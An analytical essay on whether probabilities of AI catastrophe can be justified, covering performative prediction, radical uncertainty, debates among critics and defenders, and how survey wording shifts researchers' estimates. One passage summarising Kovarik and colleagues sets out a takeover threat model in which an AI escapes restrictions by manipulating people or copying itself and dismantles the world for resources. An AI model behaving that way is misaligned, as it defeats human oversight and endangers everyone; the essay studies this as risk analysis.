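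If the public reacts in the opposite way, the forecaster can have two accurate forecasts to choose from. Suppose that when people hear a figure below 30%, they think the problem is manageable, and governments have an 80% chance of reaching an agreement. When they hear 30% or more, they conclude that everyone else will race, and the chance falls to 30%. A forecaster who publishes 20% will be right, because an 80% chance of an agreement gives a risk of 20%. One who publishes 45% will also be right, because a 30% chance of an agreement gives a risk of 45%. Speakers C and A gave these figures, and each is now self-fulfilling. The forecaster can't use the evidence about AI to choose between them, because both fit it.

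The LessWrong essayist had this in mind when telling the "Zimbabwe" commenter that beliefs about the future can have several fixed points, meaning values that remain true once people act on them. The essayist referred readers to Demski's informal story about a prediction machine, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which set off a long argument about whether such a machine would drift into making self-fulfilling prophecies. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the more general doubt that, if people are free to choose, even someone who knew everything about them and their situation might not always be able to predict what they will do. The problem is easy to see with a published forecast, because a minister who resolves to do the opposite of whatever the forecaster announces will always prove the forecaster wrong.

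Computer scientists have a formal theory of such forecasts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues called a prediction *performative* if publishing or using it changes what it predicts, and distinguished two things that a good one might be:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

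Here $\theta$ is the prediction, in this case the published figure. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of outcomes after people react to it, $Z$ is the outcome that occurs, $\ell$ is the penalty for being wrong, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over outcomes, and $\arg\min$ picks the prediction with the smallest average penalty. A *performatively stable* prediction, $\theta_{PS}$, is the best prediction for the distribution of outcomes it produces, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it. A *performatively optimal* prediction, $\theta_{PO}$, has the smallest average penalty when each prediction is judged against the outcomes it would produce.

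Perdomo and colleagues proved that a forecaster who keeps updating on the latest outcomes will settle on a stable prediction if people's reactions are weak enough. The Pichai example behaves like this. Successive forecasts of 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5% approach 40%, with the error halving each time. If the public reacted more than twice as strongly, the errors would grow. The comparison is imperfect because the forecaster in the proof learns from outcomes, and nobody will be able to observe doom and try again. A forecaster of AI risk could at most watch how governments react and revise the chance of an agreement.

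In the example with two self-fulfilling forecasts, 20% and 45%, a forecaster would get a better accuracy score by publishing 20%. If the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for doom, 0 for no doom), a correct forecast of 20% has an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a correct forecast of 45% has one of 0.2475. Here the forecast with the lower penalty also leads to the lower risk, but this isn't always so. If publishing 95% caused so much despair that the risk really became 95%, the average penalty would be 0.0475, the lowest of the three. A forecaster who cared only about her score would then publish 95%, even though doing so would make doom far more likely.

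Except in the 95% case, the published figure in these examples changes only the chance of an agreement. The risk stays at 10% with an agreement and 60% without one. A forecaster who publishes only those two figures may still frighten governments into signing, but that won't make her figures wrong. The 60% could still turn out wrong if it persuades companies to spend far more on safety research, because that may lower the risk without an agreement.

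## The argument that no probability of AI catastrophe can be justified

A forecaster who publishes a 10% risk with an agreement and a 60% risk without one has separated the danger from the response, but she still needs grounds for both figures. Some critics say that nobody has any. If they are right, splitting p(doom) into parts doesn't make it easier to defend, because the 10%, the 60% and the 30% chance of an agreement are as baseless as the 45% that A calculated from them.

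This argument goes further than the familiar complaint about false precision. Someone who objects to "19.1%" because of the decimal place will usually accept "about 20%". The critics in this section would reject "about 20%" too, because rounding an estimate doesn't add evidence for it.

### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

The idea comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Econlib's short biography, *Frank Hyneman Knight*, illustrates the difference with insurance. A shipowner can insure against storms because an underwriter can work out how often ships sink, but nobody can price a policy against an event whose probability is unknowable. Economists now call uncertainty that can't be measured *Knightian uncertainty*.

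John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years uncertain, the weather only moderately so, and roulette not uncertain in his sense. About matters like war and copper prices, he wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" (quoted in SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*). He added that because people have to act anyway, they do their best to overlook this and behave as if they had made the calculation.

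The British economist John Kay illustrated the point in a *Financial Times* column. Anyone forecasting 1941 interest rates in 1921, when Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability*, would have needed to foresee that Britain would be fighting for survival. Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, developed the argument in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They use the term for uncertainty that nobody can resolve by looking something up or describe with a known probability distribution, often because people can't list everything that might happen. They recommend asking "What is going on here?" and choosing plans that would work in many different futures.

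Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to p(doom). It considers a probability useful if observations can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. But neither survival nor catastrophe would show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. The same is true of any single forecast, as the essay in effect concedes, but its objection is that p(doom) has no collection of similar forecasts to check it against.

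### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, made the most detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reposted in 2026. They think people should ask for the evidence behind p(doom), just as they would if someone forecast an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. A forecaster might point to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for human extinction from AI.

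An insurer sets a driver's premium using the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group of comparable cases a *reference class*. Choosing one always takes judgement, and it gets harder as events become more unusual. In 2015, people could compare a possible Greek exit from the eurozone with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

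The reference class problem remains even if p(doom) is treated as a personal degree of belief. Cosmos Institute cites Hájek's argument that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. Before giving odds on a one-off event, a person has to decide what kind of event it is. Someone who classes AI extinction as "new technology going wrong" will probably give a lower figure than someone who classes it as "less intelligent species meets more intelligent one".

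A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computation AGI would need, which assume that it would need roughly as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones behind the asteroid estimates, and point out that even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of AGI.

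The remaining possible justification is the forecaster's track record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports each one exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, which is ten thousand times too high for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F outscores G.

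Write $\varepsilon$ for G's floor of 0.01. The two differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below $\varepsilon$, and only slightly on those. Averaged over all events, the gap in their scores is of the order of $\varepsilon^2$ under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is of the order of $\varepsilon^3$ under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. After $N$ forecasts, luck moves an average score by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, and that has to be much smaller than the gap:

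$$\sqrt{0.1/N} \ll \varepsilon^2 \;\Rightarrow\; N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8 \qquad\quad \sqrt{0.1/N} \ll \varepsilon^3 \;\Rightarrow\; N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = 10^{12}$$

Detecting the exaggeration of small risks would therefore take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. These totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and most of the luck cancels out. The other assumptions then give roughly 100,000 forecasts under either score, or about 1,000 if the organiser asks only about events with a true probability below 1%. A tournament of that size is conceivable, so the exaggeration can be detected, though it is harder to detect than most people would guess. Even then, skill at forecasting bank failures and earthquakes might not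 carry over to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' errors are mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the people citing high estimates to argue for restricting AI are the ones who must justify them. They don't mind researchers producing forecasts or companies using them, but they object to governments relying on them, because they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

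The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that the same uncertainty applies to this claim, and asked how anyone could know it. People can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as doctors do with many habits. But they need some understanding of the causes, and the essay denies that anyone has a reliable model of them.

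It is also hard to discuss the subject without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people interpret the same figure very differently. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought this figure was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that a techno-optimist's p(doom) should be near 0.015%.

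They call their objection empirical and don't claim that one-off events can never have probabilities. Evidence could therefore overcome it in principle, though they didn't expect this soon. In 2024 they wrote that there was little evidence to change anyone's mind about AI risk in either direction. That claim has been harder to defend since the Hugging Face attack, although the attack gives little idea of how often a loss of control would end in extinction.

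In their later *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, they repeat that the probabilities lack "meaningful epistemic foundations" and add that nobody can reliably estimate the costs and benefits of each policy either. For example, a rule that limits who can build powerful AI might reduce the risk, or it might increase it by concentrating the technology in a few companies, and a more accurate p(doom) wouldn't settle which.

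### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Another argument would apply even if forecasters had more cases to study. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that no scientific method can predict that growth. Anyone who could describe today what scientists will discover in 2040 would already have discovered it.

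The physicist David Deutsch developed this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes between prediction, which follows from good explanations, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet, so they did not even consider it unlikely. He applies the distinction to Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving the century. P(doom) depends on future knowledge in two ways, since nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence or how to make it safe.

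The unpredictability of knowledge is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know what researchers will find, but a weaker one to someone who gives odds that they will find *something*. A drug company can't know whether a compound works until the trials end, but it can estimate the chance from how earlier compounds fared. Popper's and Deutsch's followers could answer that the company has thousands of earlier compounds to count, while AI safety researchers have nothing similar. That is a fair answer, but it relies on the lack of a reference class rather than on the unpredictability of knowledge.

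*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* offers a way to decide without such probabilities. People should propose courses of action, criticise them as hard as the importance of the decision warrants, and choose the one that best survives. If more than one survives, they should continue the process. This describes well how a good committee works, but a government may have to vote while more than one option still survives.

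### Models simple enough to study

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) give reasons to doubt that researchers could build the missing theory. They ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to test the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this hypothesis *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction.

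They explain the method with the example of a rocket. Alice points her rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, even if the model represents fuel and thrust accurately. The argument itself shows that a model must include the Moon's motion to test it.

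They do the same for the argument that an extremely powerful AI would be fatal. The argument holds that people can't fully specify what they value, so a model can't just give the AI two buttons marked "help" and "harm". It also holds that the AI would take the world apart for resources, so the model needs a world that an AI can dismantle. The model needs an outcome that represents extinction, which a boat-racing game lacks even if the boats can crash. Finally, the argument assumes the AI would escape any restrictions, so the model must include at least one way around them, such as manipulating people or making copies of itself.

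A rigorous proof also requires experts to be able to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do this for some forms of poker and for simple toy problems, but these leave out most of what the argument concerns. The real world includes all of it, but nobody can work out the best strategy there. Each condition makes a model harder to analyse, and Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model meeting all of them might be too complex for rigorous study. Experiments are not an easy substitute, because they may require building the powerful AI that people are worried about. The risk might therefore be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

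This does not prove that no such theory is possible. They note that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model, and that the hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which real systems may never reach. If they are right, though, the critics can't take reassurance from the lack of a proof of danger, because the same complexity would make safety hard to prove.

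### How choices reveal probabilities

The oldest reply is that people can't avoid having probabilities, because their choices reveal them. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by betting, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view. Both showed that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money. Suppose a man thinks 30p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. He will sell both for 90p, and must then pay out £1 whatever the weather.

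On this view, refusing to state a number changes little, because actions imply one. A minister is deciding whether to make companies wait a year before releasing a new AI system. She believes the delay would cost £50 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would do £1,000 billion of damage if it happened. (The example uses a disaster that people survive, because it's unclear how to put a price on extinction.) The two options cost the same on average if the chance of disaster is 50/1,000, or 5%. If she cares only about average cost and refuses the delay, she is acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if she says nobody can know it.

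Her choice doesn't show whether she thinks the chance is 4% or one in a billion, or whether either belief is reasonable. Ramsey and de Finetti explain what it means to have a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept their account and still ask why anyone else should act on her probability.

Scott Alexander replied to sceptics on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which defends probabilities that don't come from counting how often something happens. His simplest argument is that "about 5%" claims no more knowledge than "very unlikely" does. Everyone accepts that a space engineer can call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but a Pluto landing by then is also very unlikely, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy is far less likely still. A percentage lets her say how unlikely she means.

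Critics say that giving a probability implies more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander answers by comparing a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without revealing how. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although the speaker knows a great deal about the fair coin and nothing about the unknown process. He concludes that a probability describes the relative likelihood of outcomes, and that a listener who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

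However, new evidence changes the probability for only one of the coins. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin. For the biased coin it is 11/12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. Someone deciding whether to act on a 50% estimate now or wait for more evidence therefore needs to know how much that evidence could change the estimate.

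Alexander adds that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know quite a lot, including that most technologies don't destroy the world. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a 2024 podcast episode, disputes the 50% default. One problem with the default is that it depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent AI rule and a good future might give each a third, which puts extinction at 33% and existential catastrophe at 67%. Alexander's point that nobody is that ignorant is a good reply, but it doesn't settle how much a person's scattered knowledge should change the estimate.

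For readers who insist that such figures aren't really probabilities, Scott Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way. He has in mind figures from teams such as Samotsvety, whose forecasts of ordinary events have proved reliable. Cosmos Institute rejects the offer. It argues that if the figure is a rough heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by the value of the human future, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for such inputs. The second demand may be too strict, since governments often have to use poor inputs.

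### The space shuttle and the burden of proof

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to lead Cambridge's research centres on existential risk and AI, bases his argument on that necessity. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for a delay. Their managers at first agreed, then overruled them after NASA officials objected.

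NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the Challenger accident, found that the engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Neither figure came from a large statistical trial, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and waiting had drawbacks too. Price concludes that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. The shuttle program flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

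That later record also separates the shuttle from AI. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about and had seen seals damaged on earlier flights. Price accepts that the link between experts and danger is less direct with AI, but considers this a difference of degree. A critic could reply that a car accident and an alien landing also differ in degree, and that the degree matters.

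Price's principle also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which argues that the more precautionary a restriction is, the stronger its justification must be. Price would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss the danger, as an emergency room treats many false alarms to avoid missing one heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, as a court puts it on the prosecution.

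Price also has to explain why his principle doesn't rule out almost everything, since someone can always describe a tiny chance of disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". A sceptic who thinks those claims baseless won't accept that answer. But Price needs much less than a precise p(doom). As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about 1 in 10 million flights. His opponents would then have to show that the danger is smaller than that, but they say nobody has a theory good enough to show it.

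### A set of probabilities instead of one

Some philosophers look for a middle position between one number and none. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they feel the same about black. No single probability fits both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have a chance below 50% in the unknown urn, although every ball is one or the other.

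People who hold *imprecise credences* have a set of probabilities instead of one. Someone might give the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn as a range from 20% to 80%. Isaac Levi, who denied that people can assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between, was an early advocate of such sets. Keynes had allowed for something similar in 1921. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he saw no reason why a walker must judge rain more likely than not, less likely, or equally likely.

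Suppose the minister puts the chance of the £1,000 billion disaster at anything from 1% to 20%. The average loss if she does nothing is then between £10 billion and £200 billion. Whether this helps her depends on what the delay costs:

| Cost of the delay | Chance of disaster at which the delay pays for itself | Verdict for a range of 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | 0.5% | Delay |
| £50 billion | 5% | Undecided |
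| £300 billion | 30% | Don't delay |

If the delay is cheap, every probability in her set favours it, and if it is very expensive, every probability favours the release, so she doesn't need a single figure in either case. If the delay costs £50 billion, the lower probabilities favour the release and the higher ones favour the delay. Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set, so it permits both.

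She could add a rule, such as comparing worst cases. That rule favours delay, which costs £50 billion, because doing nothing could cost £200 billion on average. But the result then depends on the top of her range, and a colleague whose range stops at 4% will reach the opposite answer. Critics who ask why anyone should believe "10%" can also ask why the range ends at 20%. Widening the range doesn't help, because a range from 0% to 100% leaves her undecided unless one option is better whether or not the disaster happens.

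Imprecise credences can also let people turn down a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga described a pair of bets like these. One loses £10 if the major powers sign an AI agreement by 2030 and wins £15 if they don't, while the other wins £15 if they sign and loses £10 if they don't. Someone who puts the chance of an agreement between 10% and 80% may refuse each bet, because the first loses money on average if the chance is 80% and the second does if it is 10%. Together the bets pay £5 whatever happens. Defenders say that a sensible person would consider the two offers together, but governments often face related decisions years apart.

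Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice resembles choosing with a very wide set of probabilities. They favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions about AI turn out to be wrong, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Like the £5 billion delay, these make sense across a wide range of risks. They concede that not all policies are like this. Encouraging companies to release AI models that anyone can download would spread power and strengthen defences if AI is an ordinary technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now and staying ready to change course. Someone whose range ran from 1% to 20% might be unable to recommend even that, so the advice suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lower end more plausible.

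## What surveys show about how wording changes the answer

People who want better grounds for a p(doom) than one person's judgement often cite surveys of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series, which began in 2016. In September 2026 it published the fourth round, using answers collected in December 2024. The median researcher put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, compared with 5% in the 2023 round. The mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

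AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents the companies building the most advanced AI, because their researchers publish less and less in those venues.

The median doubled, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents switch between those two answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the latest round the share was 51% across all the wordings, while the mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%.

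The answers also varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania noted that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, some as high as 100%. He asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with that. One of his readers suspected that some of the low figures assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Nobody can check, because AI Impacts attached no condition to the question. AI Impacts also asked the researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

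### Three versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the catastrophe question. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

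| Cause or deadline in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | People answering in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

The loss-of-control version describes a narrower event than the general version, but it received a higher median in both years. Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. The general version also covers catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that obeys them. Write $D$ for a catastrophe caused by AI advances of any kind and $L$ for one caused by loss of control. Then

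$$P(D) = P(L) + P(D \text{ without } L) \ge P(L)$$

because no probability is below zero. A person who gave 5% for $D$ and 10% for $L$ would have to put the chance of all the other AI catastrophes at −5%.

No respondent did this, because nobody saw more than one version. The table compares answers from different people, so it can show incoherence only indirectly. If every researcher would rate $D$ at least as likely as $L$ when asked about both, then at least as many would answer above any given percentage for $D$ as for $L$, and neither the median nor the mean could be higher for $L$. Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, only luck in who received which version could reverse that order. In 2023 the mean for $L$ was 3.2 points higher, and given how much the answers varied, luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

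Some researchers would probably contradict themselves if they answered both versions, but the data don't show who or how many. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A specific story is easier to imagine than a general category, and the phrase "human inability to control" AI suggests one. Some people may instead have misread the question as asking how likely catastrophe is *if* humans can't control AI, and they could coherently give that a much higher figure.

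Grace and colleagues called the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for these three versions. The means differ by at most five points, whereas the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers are from the mean, is more than 20 points for each version. The 100-year version also had a slightly lower mean than the version without a deadline, as consistency requires.

### Conditions, examples and thresholds

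Other changes of wording had larger effects. Nearly all the 2023 respondents also answered a conditional question. AI Impacts asked them to assume that *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. This is surprising, because AI that never became so capable would presumably be less dangerous. Having to divide up 100% may have reminded people of ways things could go well, and some may not have considered a loss of power extremely bad.

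The two questions also showed different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have used the same survey to report either that researchers had become much less worried or that their views had barely changed.

Wording has a still larger effect on dates. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would arrive by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two milestones should come at about the same time, but the gap was 56 years in this round and 69 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues did not know why. They noted that only the HLMI question told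 respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupation question had respondents consider several specific occupations before estimating a date for all of them.

The wording of the survey question affects any p(doom) calculated by multiplying the chance that AGI arrives by the chance of doom if it does. For doom by 2050, the chance that AGI arrives would be above 50% based on the question about tasks and below 50% based on the question about occupations.

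The format of the question also affects the answer. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others gave the chance that it would arrive by certain years. Answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers in the second implied a 50% chance within 34.

People can easily lose such details when they repeat the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than AI Impacts set, and a reader who relied on this description would think the two groups had estimated dates for very different achievements.

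The most extreme effect that Grace and colleagues mention comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events. Without examples, someone who thinks extinction very improbable may say 5% because it sounds small, although it means one chance in 20. Grace and colleagues thought that AI researchers' mathematical training might protect them from this, and noted that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. That is some reassurance, but they did not test their own respondents with examples.

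Asking about extinction also puts the idea in people's minds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for its framing and reported the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination. Portfolio compares the latest results with a different survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words and only 3% named existential risk. The results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something nearer. When AI Impacts gave researchers a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same of AI causing a catastrophe.

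In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of AI Impacts' general question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets, choosing from ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The added word may explain some of the difference, because it tells people to leave out at least some of what might be done to reduce the danger. The paper also lists other possible reasons, including the self-selected audience, the ranges and more than two years of progress in AI, and the results can't show how much each contributed.

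Surveys can also give similar percentages for events of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths *or* a loss of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina did more financial damage than that. A headline that experts see "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could refer to this study or to AI Impacts' question about extinction.

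### Who answers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Both asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Answers to the second question were higher overall (Bensinger, *existential risk from ai survey results*, 2021).

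The survey is too old to show what people like its respondents think now, but it contrasts usefully with AI Impacts' method because Bensinger asked everyone both questions. The order of the answers also makes sense, because researchers might work out how to make AI safe and a company might ignore them, which would be a failure of AI systems but not a shortage of research. Neither question covers an AI that does exactly what a dictator wants, so even adding the answers together wouldn't give a p(doom).

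In the discussion of *existential risk from ai survey results*, one commenter found the results notably higher than published estimates, but warned that most of those estimates concerned different things. For example, one covered only the years before 2070 and one type of catastrophe. The discussion also includes three guesses at what else might explain the difference: chance, people giving lower figures when they put their names to them, and the influence of knowing that the survey came from Bensinger.

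In a more recent example, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledged the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

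AI Impacts has tried harder than most to keep worried people from being overrepresented in its surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained the methods in its *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried people volunteering in large numbers.

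Some people refused to take the AI Impacts survey because they thought the whole subject silly. Grace knew of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that people's opinions might account for about 10% of refusals, though she doubted it was that many. If 85% of those invited did not respond and a tenth of them would have answered 0%, these people make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the median for the whole group is at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which Grace reports was still 5%. The weak point is the assumption about the other non-respondents, because nobody knows what they think.

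### A spread of opinion is not a track record

Even a good sample would show only what researchers believe, and they could be wrong. Grace and colleagues pointed out that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. The spread of answers is another reason for doubt, because if some people say 1% and others 25% or more, many of them must be far from the right figure. The forecasts also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart, the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

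Grace and colleagues noted that averaging many rough guesses can give an accurate result. This works when people's errors cancel out, but errors caused by a question's wording push many answers in the same direction, and surveying more people doesn't remove them. Forecasting tournaments, which record predictions about events that can be checked, provide better evidence about accuracy.

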